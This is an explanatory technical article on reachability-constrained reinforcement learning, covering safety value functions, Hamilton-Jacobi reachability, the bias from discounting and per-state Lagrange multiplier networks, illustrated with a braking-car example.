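# Reachability-constrained reinforcement learning with multiplier networks

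## Background: reinforcement learning with safety constraints

Reachability-constrained reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a controller, such as the software that steers a car or flies a drone, to do its task well without ever breaking a safety rule. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that trains a program by trial and error, using a numerical score. Most attempts to make it safe limit the average amount of harm. Reachability methods instead limit the harm at the worst moment of each run, and apply that limit separately at every starting point from which safety is possible. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first of these methods, RCRL. A second, RESPO, extended the approach in 2023 to environments that involve chance.

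### States, policies and values

A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment. For a car, it might include the position, the speed and the location of everything nearby. An *action* is what the controller does next, such as pressing the brake by a certain amount. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a *reward*, a number that is high when the task is going well. A *policy*, written π, is the rule that maps each state to an action, and a *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions that results from following the policy. If the next state depends only on the current state and action, the process is a Markov decision process (MDP).

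The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest total reward over time. This total may be infinite if the task never ends, so most methods multiply a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where the *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 100, and a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introductory page on the subject, gives the intuition as "cash now is better than cash later", though the mathematical convenience matters at least as much.

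The *value function* of a policy is the discounted total it can expect from a given state:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big]$$

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and the symbol 𝔼 stands for an average over whatever randomness the policy and environment contain. Nobody has to wait for an infinite sum to finish in order to estimate this. The value of a state equals the reward there plus γ times the value of the state that comes next, a relation known as the Bellman equation, and it suggests a learning rule. Take one step, observe the reward r and the new state s′, and move the old estimate a small way (a fraction α) towards the new evidence:

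$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

This is temporal-difference learning. It works from sampled steps alone and needs no equations for how the car moves, which makes it *model-free*. Model-based methods start from such equations or learn them first.

In a small problem, the estimates fit in a table with one row per state. A car has far too many states for a table, so the estimates usually come from a neural network, a function with many adjustable parameters that takes the state as its input. Many modern algorithms train two networks, a *critic* that estimates values and an *actor* that is the policy itself. The critic often takes an action as well as a state, and its output, written Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Training adjusts the actor's parameters to raise the critic's estimate. The critic's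 estimates have to be updated as the actor changes, which is one reason the relative speed of the updates matters so much in the convergence proofs for RCRL and RESPO.

### A budget for harm

The simplest way to account for safety is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward whenever something goes wrong, but the designer has to guess the size of the penalty. If it is too small, the car will go faster even when that causes collisions, and if it is too large, the car may hardly move. Constrained reinforcement learning instead measures safety separately from reward.

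Reinforcement learning with safety constraints first needs a formal safety rule. The state constraint h(s) assigns each state a number, which is positive if the state breaks the rule and zero or negative if the state satisfies it. For a car that must stay two metres from every obstacle, h could be two minus the distance in metres to the nearest one. Yu and colleagues use this convention, but *CrossSafe* (2026), a paper on safety filters, marks failure with a negative h. RESPO uses a version that is never negative and is zero for all states that obey the rule.

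From h comes a *cost* signal c(s), which in RCRL's notation is 1 in a state that breaks the rule and 0 elsewhere. Costs accumulate just as rewards do. The cost value function V_c is the expected discounted sum of costs from a state, and it obeys the same kind of Bellman equation. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an MDP with such a cost and an upper limit on it:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_0}\big[V^{\pi}(s)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_0}\big[V_c^{\pi}(s)\big] \le \eta$$

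The symbol d₀ stands for the distribution of start states, and η is the *cost budget*. The general framework allows any cost. A budget works well for costs whose total matters, such as wear and tear on a robot's components, an example given in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020). It suits collisions less well, since a policy can meet an average budget and still crash from some of its start states.

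The standard way to enforce the budget is an old device from constrained optimisation, the Lagrange multiplier. It is a single non-negative number λ that sets a price on cost, and it folds the objective and the constraint into one expression:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = -\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_0}\big[V^{\pi}(s)\big] + \lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_0}\big[V_c^{\pi}(s)\big] - \eta\Big)$$

The aim is to find the policy that minimizes the maximum of this expression over λ. If a policy exceeds the budget, the bracket is positive, so the expression grows without limit as λ increases, and the policy cannot be the minimum. If a policy is under budget, the bracket is negative, so the expression is largest at λ = 0, where only the reward term remains. The minimum is therefore the best policy within budget, which is the solution to the original problem.

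Training approximates this by alternating two small steps. With λ fixed, the algorithm adjusts the policy so as to lower the expression, which amounts to raising reward minus λ times cost. Then, with the policy fixed, it adjusts λ upwards along the slope of the same expression, and that slope is simply the overspend:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big\{0,\; \lambda + \beta\,(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_0}[V_c^{\pi}(s)] - \eta)\big\}$$

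Suppose the budget is 25, the current policy has an expected cost of 40, and the step size β is 0.01. Then λ rises by 0.15. It keeps rising while the cost exceeds 25, and the growing penalty pushes the policy towards caution. If the cost drops to 20, λ falls by 0.05 and reward regains some weight. The designer still has to choose the budget, but no longer has to guess the penalty because the procedure finds it.

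A weakness of this update is that λ responds late to changes in the policy. Each update adds the latest difference between the cost and its limit to a running total, so λ reflects past violations more than the present one. It is still high after the cost has fallen below the limit, and still low when the cost rises above it again. Control engineers call this integral control. Stooke and colleagues showed the effect in a simulated robot task with a cost limit of 200, where the cost and λ oscillated throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart. They damped the oscillations by making λ also respond to the current size of the violation and its rate of change. Oscillation remains a problem, and *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) aims to reduce it with a more elaborate controller that includes the plain update and the version by Stooke and colleagues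 as special cases.

The convergence proofs that Stooke and colleagues cite require λ to change more slowly than the policy, but a slow λ may take the algorithm through many policies that break the constraint during training before the penalty takes full effect. RCRL keeps the alternating scheme and the slow multiplier updates, but replaces the single number λ with a multiplier network that returns a separate weight for each state.

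### Safe now and safe later

Suppose a car is travelling fast towards a wall, and the safety constraint is a minimum distance from the wall. The car is still further away than that minimum, so it currently satisfies the constraint. But full braking will not stop it in time and there is no room to swerve, so it will hit the wall whatever the driver does. Braking would have prevented the crash if the driver had started earlier, when the car was further away or moving more slowly.

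The *safe set* contains every state that satisfies the constraint now, including states where a car can no longer brake in time to avoid violating it later. A designer needs the smaller set of states from which the constraint can hold forever, and that set depends on the policy. If the car starts somewhat farther back, a policy that brakes at once never violates the constraint, while a policy that waits another second does. This starting state is therefore in the *feasible set* of the first policy but not of the second. The *largest feasible set* contains every state from which at least one policy stays safe forever.

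Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the difference with an emergency-braking task, for which they trained a policy under a reachability constraint. After 50 training steps, the policy drove the car into states where it had not yet broken the safety rule but, under that policy, inevitably would. After 10,000 steps, the car's trajectory avoided those states. They say that a policy's feasible set typically starts small, because random initial parameters produce erratic actions, and expands during training towards the optimal policy's feasible set.

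The largest feasible set depends only on the environment and the safety rule, so it stays the same throughout training, but it is hard to find. It is not known in advance, and the policy's behavior early in training reveals little about it, since a crash may be due to either the policy or the starting point. With control barrier functions, an engineer approximates the set conservatively by designing an energy-like function of the state, which the controller must keep within bounds. Yu and colleagues object that such hand-made functions tend to rule out states that the policy could handle safely, which reduces its reward. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, an older line of work in control theory, computes the set instead.

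### From control theory to learned policies

Control theorists worked on reachability computations for decades before these were used in machine learning, and some of them already ranked safety above performance. In *Controllers for reachability specifications for hybrid systems*, Lygeros and colleagues (1999) proposed a two-stage design that first finds the least restrictive class of controllers that guarantees safety, then picks the most efficient controller within that class. Their examples included a steam boiler and a system for managing an aircraft's flight.

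Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, supplied a numerical method for the safety stage. The method starts with a set of failure states, such as two aircraft within the five-mile horizontal separation that American regulators require. It then works backwards to the *backward reachable set*, which contains all states from which the system can end up in failure whatever the controller does. From any state outside this set, the controller can avoid failure. For an aircraft, the set stretches many miles ahead of the nose and hardly at all behind the tail. The calculation is set up as a game between an evader, who controls one aircraft, and a pursuer, who represents the other aircraft or any bounded disturbance and always makes the worst possible move for the evader. Mitchell and colleagues proved that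 the solution of a Hamilton-Jacobi partial differential equation describes the set exactly.

The method requires a lot of computing power because it solves the equation on a grid that covers the whole state space, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. At 100 points per dimension, three dimensions need a million grid points and six need a trillion. Mitchell and colleagues found the method fast enough for interactive use in one to three dimensions, and slow but feasible in four or five. Nearly two decades later, Ganai, Gao and Herbert still put its practical limit at six dimensions in their 2024 survey, *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*. The method also requires a mathematical model of the system, which an engineer may not have.

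Reinforcement learning can handle many more dimensions and work without the model, but its standard equations add up rewards over time, whereas safety depends on the single worst moment. Replacing the sum with a worst case breaks the usual convergence argument, which requires each update to be a *contraction*, meaning that it shrinks the gap between any two sets of estimates by at least a fixed factor, so that every starting guess leads to the same answer. The worst-case update is not a contraction. If every state is initially estimated to be disastrous, each state looks as bad as its successor, and the updates do not reduce the error.

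Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by adding a discount factor to the worst-case equation, which makes the update a contraction again. They checked the sets their algorithm learned against analytic and numerical solutions, then trained safety policies for simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions, three times the limit for grids. RCRL adopted this discounting. Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, call it ad hoc because it does not follow from any objective defined over whole trajectories, and they point out that it does not guarantee reaching the exact Hamilton-Jacobi solution once a network approximates the values.

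Fisac and colleagues carried over only the first half of the 1999 design. Their algorithm learns the safest possible policy and ignores reward, so a car trained this way would keep as far from every obstacle as it could, even if it never reached its destination. Yu and colleagues argue that such caution is unnecessary in most states, because the safest action is required only at the edge of the feasible set and the controller can pursue its task well inside it. Some researchers exploited this by training two policies. In 2021, for instance, Chen and others used reachability to train a racing car's back-up policy purely for safety, and the car switched between this policy and one trained for performance.

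RCRL uses a single policy. It keeps the CMDP's reward objective but replaces the budget on average cost with a constraint on the safety value function V_h, the largest value of h along the trajectory from a state. This combines the two stages of Lygeros and colleagues into one training problem, in which the algorithm must find the region where safety is possible while learning to perform well inside it.

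## The safety value function and the largest feasible set

### The worst moment of a trajectory

If an environment involves no chance, the start state and the policy together determine the whole trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Yu and colleagues assume this for RCRL. (With chance, the largest h varies from run to run, which is the problem that RESPO addresses.) The safety value function of a policy π is then the largest h anywhere on the trajectory:

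$$V_h^{\pi}(s) = \max_{t \ge 0} h(s_t), \qquad s_0 = s$$

A single h can cover several rules if it is the largest of their values. In one of Yu and colleagues' tests, a simulated drone must keep its height z between 0.5 and 1.5. Here, h is the larger of 0.5 − z and z − 1.5, which is positive whenever the drone is too low or too high.

If V_h is zero or negative at a state, then h is zero or negative at every later step, and the policy never breaks the rule from there. If V_h is positive, the policy breaks the rule at least once. So the feasible set of a policy is exactly the set of states where its safety value is at most zero, which mathematicians call the *zero sublevel set* of the function:

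$$\mathcal{S}_f^{\pi} = \{\, s : V_h^{\pi}(s) \le 0 \,\}$$

The best that any policy can do from a state is the optimal safety value function, and its zero sublevel set is the largest feasible set:

$$V_h^{*}(s) = \min_{\pi} V_h^{\pi}(s), \qquad \mathcal{S}_f = \{\, s : V_h^{*}(s) \le 0 \,\}$$

At any state, the minimum safety value over all policies is at most zero exactly when at least one policy has a value of at most zero there. No policy's value is below the minimum, so every policy's feasible set lies inside the largest one.

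One policy is enough to keep the system safe from every state in the largest feasible set, although the definition seems to allow a different policy for each start state. This matters because the method trains only one policy. Each state in the set is the start of a safe trajectory. After the first step, the rest of that trajectory is still safe, so the next state is also in the set. Every state in the set therefore has at least one action that keeps the system in the set, and a policy that always picks such an action stays inside forever. *Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) uses a slightly more general form of this argument, in which any policy that takes only such actions keeps the system in the set, even if it chooses among them at random.

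### Two recursive equations

Taking the maximum over an infinite trajectory sounds as impractical as adding up an infinite sum of rewards, and the way around it is similar. The largest h on a trajectory is either the h at the first state or the largest h on the rest. With s′ as the state that follows s under the policy, this gives

$$V_h^{\pi}(s) = \max\{\, h(s),\; V_h^{\pi}(s') \,\}$$

Yu and colleagues call this the *self-consistency condition*, and it holds for every policy. To get the corresponding equation for the optimum, let the controller choose its first action. The choice has no effect on h(s), which belongs to the present state, so it matters only through the next state:

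$$V_h^{*}(s) = \max\big\{\, h(s),\; \min_{a} V_h^{*}(s') \,\big\}$$

This is the *safety Bellman equation*, which Yu and colleagues take from Fisac and colleagues. Solving it yields the largest feasible set and a policy. The equation does not include the reward r, and the policy takes the action with the lowest V_h* in every state, even when the system is far from violating the constraint.

The self-consistency condition has no minimum over actions, so it measures how safe a given policy is, whatever that policy was trained to do. RCRL is built on this condition because it can be used on a policy that is also pursuing reward. However, the resulting values describe only the current policy, so they give that policy's feasible set rather than the largest one.

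### The braking car

A car on a straight road gives a numerical example of the difference. Let d be the distance in metres to the front of an obstacle, v the speed and b the maximum braking deceleration, and suppose the car can neither steer nor reverse. The car must not go past the front of the obstacle, so h = −d. If d is negative, the car has gone |d| metres too far.

The safest policy is to brake fully at once. From speed v, the car then travels v²/(2b) metres before it stops. The gap shrinks all the way, so the worst moment is the end, when h equals the stopping distance minus the original gap:

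$$V_h^{*}(d, v) = \frac{v^2}{2b} - d$$

At 20 m/s and 5 m/s² of braking, the stopping distance is 400/10 = 40 metres. A car 50 metres away has a value of −10 and can stop with 10 metres to spare. A car 30 metres away has a value of +10. It satisfies the constraint now, since h is −30, but it is outside the largest feasible set and will overshoot by 10 metres even with full braking.

A policy that brakes at only 2.5 m/s² needs 80 metres to stop from 20 m/s, so its value at a distance of 50 metres is +30. The start state is in the largest feasible set but not in the feasible set of this policy.

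The formula also satisfies the safety Bellman equation. Under full braking, the stopping distance shrinks exactly as fast as the gap, so V_h* stays constant. If the car coasts instead, V_h* rises by v metres every second. At 20 m/s and 60 metres, the value is −20, so the car can coast for one second before the value reaches zero, after which it must brake fully to avoid the obstacle. A policy that follows the safety Bellman equation alone brakes even when it doesn't need to. With the obstacle a kilometre away, the value is −960 if the car brakes now and −940 if it coasts for a second first. Lower values are safer, so the policy brakes immediately and the car stops 960 metres from the obstacle.

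### Hand-designed energy functions

The car is a rare case in which a formula for V_h* exists. For most systems nobody has one, and engineers have often written down a simpler condition instead. With a control barrier function, the usual idea is that h may rise towards zero only slowly, and more slowly the closer it gets. The version that Yu and colleagues tested against RCRL is

$$\dot{h}(s) + \mu\, h(s) \le 0$$

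where ḣ is the rate of change of h and μ is a constant between 0 and 1 that the designer picks. For the car, h rises at the rate v, so the condition becomes v ≤ μd. With μ = 0.1, a car at 20 m/s needs a gap of 200 metres, five times its stopping distance. A car that is 100 metres away could stop with 60 metres to spare, but the condition excludes it. A car that starts at 200 metres and only just meets the condition begins by braking at 2 m/s², then brakes ever more gently as it slows down. It never uses more than two fifths of its braking power.

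A larger μ gives the right gap at only one speed. With μ = 0.5, the required gap at 20 m/s is 40 metres, which equals the stopping distance. At 10 m/s, the condition requires 20 metres, although the car needs only 10. At 30 m/s, it allows a gap of 60 metres, although the car needs 90. To keep meeting the condition from there, the car would have to brake at 15 m/s², three times its limit. The required gap grows in proportion to speed, while the stopping distance grows with its square, so no choice of μ makes them equal at every speed.

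A *safety index* has more parameters to adjust. In Yu and colleagues' notation it is

$$\varphi(s) = \sigma - (-h(s))^n + k\,\dot{h}(s)$$

and the controller must keep φ at or below zero, or reduce it by a set amount at each step if it is above. With σ = 0 and n = 1, this gives the same boundary for the car as the barrier condition with μ = 1/k. With σ = 0, n = ½ and k = 1/√(2b), it gives the true boundary. But only a designer who already knew the stopping-distance formula would pick those values. The same is true of barrier functions. If v²/(2b) − d replaces h in the barrier condition, the condition admits every state in the largest feasible set and no others, because full braking always satisfies it there. The weakness is in the guesswork and not in the theory of barrier functions.

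In Yu and colleagues' drone test, the barrier condition classed all of the permitted heights as unsafe whenever the drone was moving up or down, and the trained policy flew sideways instead of following its circular path. This is evidence against the parameters they chose, and more tuning might have found better ones. Learning V_h from data removes the need to search for them.

### Why the learned version has a discount

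Without a discount, the update is not a contraction and can leave a far too pessimistic starting guess unchanged. *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) shows that any constant worse than the worst possible value of h is a false solution of the undiscounted equation.

Grid-based solvers avoid the false solutions by starting from V = h, from which the updates lead to the right answer. This helps RCRL little, because its policy keeps changing and the estimates for each new policy start from those for the old one.

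The discounted update of Fisac and colleagues, which Yu and colleagues adopted, is

$$(\mathcal{T}V)(s) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\{\, h(s),\; V(s') \,\}$$

One can read γ as the probability that the run continues. With probability 1 − γ, the run ends at s and the score is h(s). Otherwise, the usual maximum applies.

The proof that this is a contraction takes only a few lines. Let V and W be any two sets of estimates, and let ‖V − W‖ be the largest gap between them at any state. The terms in h(s) outside the maximum cancel, which leaves

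$$|(\mathcal{T}V)(s) - (\mathcal{T}W)(s)| = \gamma\,\big|\max\{h(s), V(s')\} - \max\{h(s), W(s')\}\big|$$

Changing one of two numbers by some amount cannot change the larger of them by more than that amount. The right-hand side is therefore at most γ|V(s′) − W(s′)|, which is at most γ‖V − W‖. This holds at every state, so each update multiplies the largest gap by γ or less:

$$\|\mathcal{T}V - \mathcal{T}W\| \le \gamma\, \|V - W\|$$

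The proof also works for the safety Bellman equation, because taking the minimum over actions cannot widen the gap either. The equation therefore has exactly one solution, and repeated updates approach it from any starting guess. With γ = 0.99, each round of updates to all states reduces the error by at least 1%, so 69 rounds are enough to halve it.

The guarantee applies to a fixed policy. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) prove it for that case in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*. They need a separate argument for a policy that changes during learning, as does RCRL. Their method still uses the 2019 update, as do *Safe Score Matching* and *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026), which presents a method for cars.

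### The bias from discounting

The single solution of the discounted equation is not V_h. Suppose that h is −0.5 for a while and that an unavoidable violation of +1 is k steps ahead. The true value is +1 at every step before the crash. The discounted value is +1 at the crash itself, and each step backwards mixes in a little more of the −0.5. One step before, it is 0.01 × (−0.5) + 0.99 × 1 = 0.985 for γ = 0.99. In general it is

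$$V_\gamma = 1.5\,\gamma^k - 0.5$$

The value is negative once γ^k is less than a third. With γ = 0.99, this first happens at k = 110, where the value is about −0.003. A state from which no policy can prevent a crash then counts as safe because the crash is 110 steps away, or 5.5 seconds if the controller acts 20 times a second.

A higher γ moves the problem further away but slows the learning in the same proportion:

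| γ | Rounds of updates to halve an error | Steps ahead at which the crash first counts as safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 11 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 110 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 1,099 |

The limit also depends on the scale of h. If h is −m before the crash and +H at the crash, the value turns negative when k exceeds ln(1 + H/m)/ln(1/γ). With a margin of m = 5, the same violation of +1 and γ = 0.99, the value stays positive only up to 18 steps before the crash, so a state 19 steps away counts as safe. The bias is therefore worst when a system goes from a wide safety margin to a slight violation.

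For example, suppose the braking car updates ten times a second and γ is 0.99. h only rises as the car brakes to a stop, so the discounted value is a weighted average of h along the path. At 20 m/s, this average is about 5 metres below the true V_h* at any distance from the obstacle. The learned boundary is therefore at 35 metres instead of 40, and a car that starts to brake there hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s (25 km/h). With γ = 0.999, the error is about half a metre.

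In all these examples, the error makes states look safer than they are. This happens because the discounted update averages max{h(s), V(s′)} with h(s), which is never larger, so discounting can lower the value but never raise it. Every feasible state still gets a value of at most zero, but so do some infeasible ones. A method that constrains the discounted value, as RCRL does in practice, therefore enforces a looser constraint than the one in its problem statement, even if its networks fit their targets perfectly.

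This is consistent with Fisac and colleagues, who presented their method as a way to approximate the safe set. The discounted solution approaches the true one as γ approaches 1, so practitioners usually raise γ during training, but training ends with γ still below 1. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this method as a baseline and raised γ from 0.9 to 0.99. At 0.99, a state 110 steps before the crash in the first example still counts as safe.

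### Other ways to discount

Akametalu and colleagues had proposed a different discount a year before the 2019 update. If h always lies between −L and L, then h + L is never negative, and multiplying it by γ^t always makes later events count for less. In the sign convention used here, their value function is

$$Z(s) = \max_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\,\big(h(s_t) + L\big) - L$$

for a given policy. This too leads to a contraction, but its zero level is even less reliable. With L = 1, the crash in the example counts as safe from 69 steps away. Ganai and colleagues add that the 2019 update has the tighter contraction of the two, so it can learn faster.

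The older method's error has known bounds. Akametalu and colleagues state that no single level of Z marks the true boundary, but they prove that two levels enclose it. Every state with Z above zero is unsafe, and if the worst moment always comes within K steps, every unsafe state has a Z of at least −L(1 − γ^K). They drew both boundaries for a simple system with a position and a speed, and the two moved closer together as the discount became weaker. The lower level can be very cautious, however. For K = 110 and γ = 0.99, it is −0.67, so it would reject even a state where h stays at −0.5 forever.

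A more direct remedy is to multiply h itself by the discount. A positive factor never changes a sign, so the discounted value is positive exactly when the rule is broken at some point. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, develop this idea for the problem of reaching a target and note that avoiding one works the same way. For avoidance, the recursion is

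$$V(s) = \max\{\, h(s),\; \gamma V(s') \,\}$$

They prove that their operator is a contraction and has the same solution as the matching Hamilton-Jacobi equation. This answers Solanki and colleagues' complaint about the 2019 update. In the example, the value is γ^k, which is positive at any distance.

Over an unlimited time, however, this recursion gives every state that is safe forever a value of zero, whether the car has a metre to spare or a kilometre. In such a state h is negative at every step, and the discount shrinks it towards zero, so the maximum is zero. The function still separates safe states from doomed ones, but it no longer shows how safe a state is, and the separation can be tiny. With γ = 0.99, a crash 1,000 steps away has a value of 0.00004, far less than the error of a typical neural network. An h that is never negative, such as RESPO's, has the same effect. Ganai and colleagues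 note that if h is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the 2019 update and the older discounted recursion become identical, and both give γ^k.

*Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (2024) also avoids the approximation, for tasks in which a system must reach a target without entering a forbidden region. *Computing Sound and Accurate Upper and Lower Bounds on Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2025) adapts this approach to pure avoidance. The 2025 method divides the state space into a grid and computes upper and lower bounds that provably hold between the grid points as well. This guarantee is much stronger than a trained network can give, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the dimension of the state space, the same problem that led researchers to use learning.

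Chen and colleagues keep the safety margins and change how far ahead each update looks. In the 2019 update, γ has to be below 1 for stable learning and close to 1 for accuracy. Their method uses separate settings, δ for stability and λ for accuracy. The program picks a random number of steps n, averaging 1/(1 − λ), and takes the largest h that the system met over those steps. With probability δ^n, it also includes the current estimate for the state at the end. Any δ below 1 makes the update a contraction, and the solution approaches the true V_h as λ approaches 1. In the example, with λ and δ both at 0.99, the state 110 steps before the crash has a value of +0.54, and a state does not count as safe until the crash is 228 steps away.

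The next table applies each rule to the same two cases, with γ = 0.99 and L = 1.

| Rule | Value if a crash is 110 steps away | Value if h stays at −0.5 forever | Steps ahead at which the crash first counts as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discount | +1 | −0.5 | never |
| Fisac and colleagues | −0.003 | −0.5 | 110 |
| Akametalu and colleagues | −0.34 | −0.5 | 69 |
| El-Hajj and colleagues, for avoidance | +0.33 | 0 | never |
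| Chen and colleagues, λ = δ = 0.99 | +0.54 | −0.5 | 228 |

Chen and colleagues tested their rule on a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, which had to keep its balance on flat and rough ground and avoid moving obstacles. On the real robot, a headlight turned red when the learned value predicted a violation. The new rule located the boundary of the safe region and estimated the safety margin more accurately than the one-step baseline. However, they trained a walking policy first and learned its safety values afterward. RCRL has to learn the values while the policy is still changing, so n-step records collected under an old policy may give inaccurate values for the new one.

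## The constrained problem and a separate multiplier for each state

### What the policy must achieve from each start

RCRL trains a single policy, but the goal depends on where a run begins. From a start in the largest feasible set, the policy must never break the safety rule, and within that limit it should earn as much reward as possible. From any other start, every policy breaks the rule sooner or later, so the goal is only to keep the worst violation small. Yu and colleagues write the problem as

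$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_0}\big[V^{\pi}(s)\,\mathbb{1}_{s\in \mathcal{S}_f} - V_h^{\pi}(s)\,\mathbb{1}_{s\notin \mathcal{S}_f}\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_h^{\pi}(s)\le 0 \;\text{ for all } s\in \mathcal{S}_f\cap \mathcal{S}_0$$

Here S_f is the largest feasible set, S₀ contains every state in which a run can start, and 𝟙 equals 1 if the condition beside it holds and 0 otherwise. For the braking car at 20 m/s, a start 50 metres from the obstacle is feasible, so its return counts and V_h must not exceed zero. A start at 30 metres is infeasible, so its return does not count and the best policy brakes fully.

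From an infeasible start, V_h depends only on the worst violation along the trajectory. A drone that starts at rest 0.25 above its height limit has a V_h of 0.25 whether it descends at once or hovers forever. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) object in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that RCRL therefore cannot ensure a return to the feasible set, even where one is possible. Their method, RESPO, sets a different goal for such starts.

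The constraint applies only to feasible states in which a run can start. Proposition 4.1 in Yu and colleagues' paper concerns the case where a run can start in any state in S_f. Any policy that satisfies the constraint, even one that earns little reward, is then safe from every state in S_f, so its feasible set contains S_f. No policy's feasible set can be larger than S_f, so the two sets are equal.

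The proof is only two lines long because it assumes that the start states cover all of S_f. In a simulator, an engineer can begin a run anywhere, and Yu and colleagues suggest drawing starts uniformly from the safe set, which contains S_f. With a real car this would be dangerous, because some runs could start at 20 m/s a few metres from a wall. Even their simulated drone test does not meet the condition. Its runs start at most 1.5 units to either side of the centre, but the drone may fly out to 2, and a drone hovering at 1.8 never breaks the height constraint, so the starts miss some states in S_f. If the starts miss part of S_f, the guarantee covers only the feasible starts and the states that the policy reaches from them.

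### From one multiplier to a network of them

A CMDP has one constraint, on an average, and a single multiplier λ can enforce it. RCRL has a constraint at every feasible starting state, so the Lagrange method needs a multiplier for each. The right penalty for a violation varies from state to state. A car on an empty road needs no penalty to stay safe, while a car near an obstacle may need a large one. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) write in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* that summing the violations and weighting them all by one multiplier tends to make a policy too cautious in safe regions while it remains unsafe in hazardous ones.

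With continuous states there are infinitely many constraints, so no table can hold the multipliers, and a network has to compute λ(s). Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues used this idea three years before RCRL, in *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019). They wanted robots to move smoothly and save energy, so they minimized a cost while requiring a minimum level of task reward at every state. They assumed that nearby states need similar multipliers, just as nearby states have similar values, and made λ(s) an extra output of the critic.

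Bohez and colleagues tested per-state multipliers on a simulated four-legged robot that had to walk at 0.5 m/s or faster with as little power as possible. With a single multiplier, training swung between policies that walked too slowly and ones that walked too fast, although it eventually settled. With a multiplier for each state, the robot stayed closer to the target speed and incurred slightly lower penalties. They also noticed that some states cannot satisfy the constraint. For example, a pendulum that is still swinging up cannot yet earn the reward for being upright.

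*Approximate Heavily-Constrained Learning with Lagrange Multiplier Models* (Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues, 2020) proposed a learned multiplier model outside reinforcement learning, for problems such as fair ranking, where each search query can have its own constraint.

RCRL took its network from Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, who used one for safety and dealt explicitly with states where safety is impossible. Their constraint is on the cost value function, which must be at most d at every feasible start. They also gave the multipliers an interpretation:

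- If λ(s) is zero, the policy satisfies the constraint at s with room to spare.
- If λ(s) settles at a positive number, the constraint is what prevents the policy from earning more.
- If λ(s) grows without limit, no policy can satisfy the constraint at s.

Each update changes λ(s) in proportion to the violation at s, so λ(s) keeps growing if every policy violates the constraint there. A trained network can only output finite values, so Ma and colleagues chose a threshold above which they called a state infeasible. They set it to 2 in their navigation tasks, based on the relative sizes of the gradients of return and cost.

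The method with a separate multiplier for each state had fewer dangerous test episodes than three algorithms that limit average cost, in two simulated tasks where a robot had to avoid obstacles. An episode counted as dangerous if more than 10% of its actions were unsafe. The method had 3 dangerous episodes out of 100 in one task and 8 in the other, while the three alternatives had between 47 and 77. It also earned the lowest return in both tasks. The multipliers may not explain the whole difference, because the underlying learning algorithms differed too.

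Later work has used multiplier networks with other constraints. *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) combines one with a safety index, and RCRL combines one with V_h. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), the constraint limits how far a robot may depart from human corrections and allows larger departures in states where the corrections vary.

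### Training without knowing the feasible set

The Lagrangian of the RCRL problem is

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_0}\big[-V^{\pi}(s)\,\mathbb{1}_{s\in \mathcal{S}_f} + V_h^{\pi}(s)\,\mathbb{1}_{s\notin \mathcal{S}_f}\big] + \int_{\mathcal{S}_0} V_h^{\pi}(s)\,\lambda(s)\,\mathbb{1}_{s\in \mathcal{S}_f}\,ds$$

Every term depends on S_f, which nobody knows in advance. Yu and colleagues therefore use a *surrogate Lagrangian* that treats all starts alike:

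$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_0}\big[-V^{\pi}(s) + \lambda(s)\,V_h^{\pi}(s)\big]$$

Replacing the integral with an average over starts scales each constraint by the probability of its start. Ma and colleagues had already made this change for their own constraint, on the grounds that a positive factor does not affect whether a policy satisfies it. The factor does affect the speed of learning, since a start that comes up a hundredth as often has a multiplier that grows a hundredth as fast. (In practice, RCRL averages over the states that the system visits and not just the starts.)

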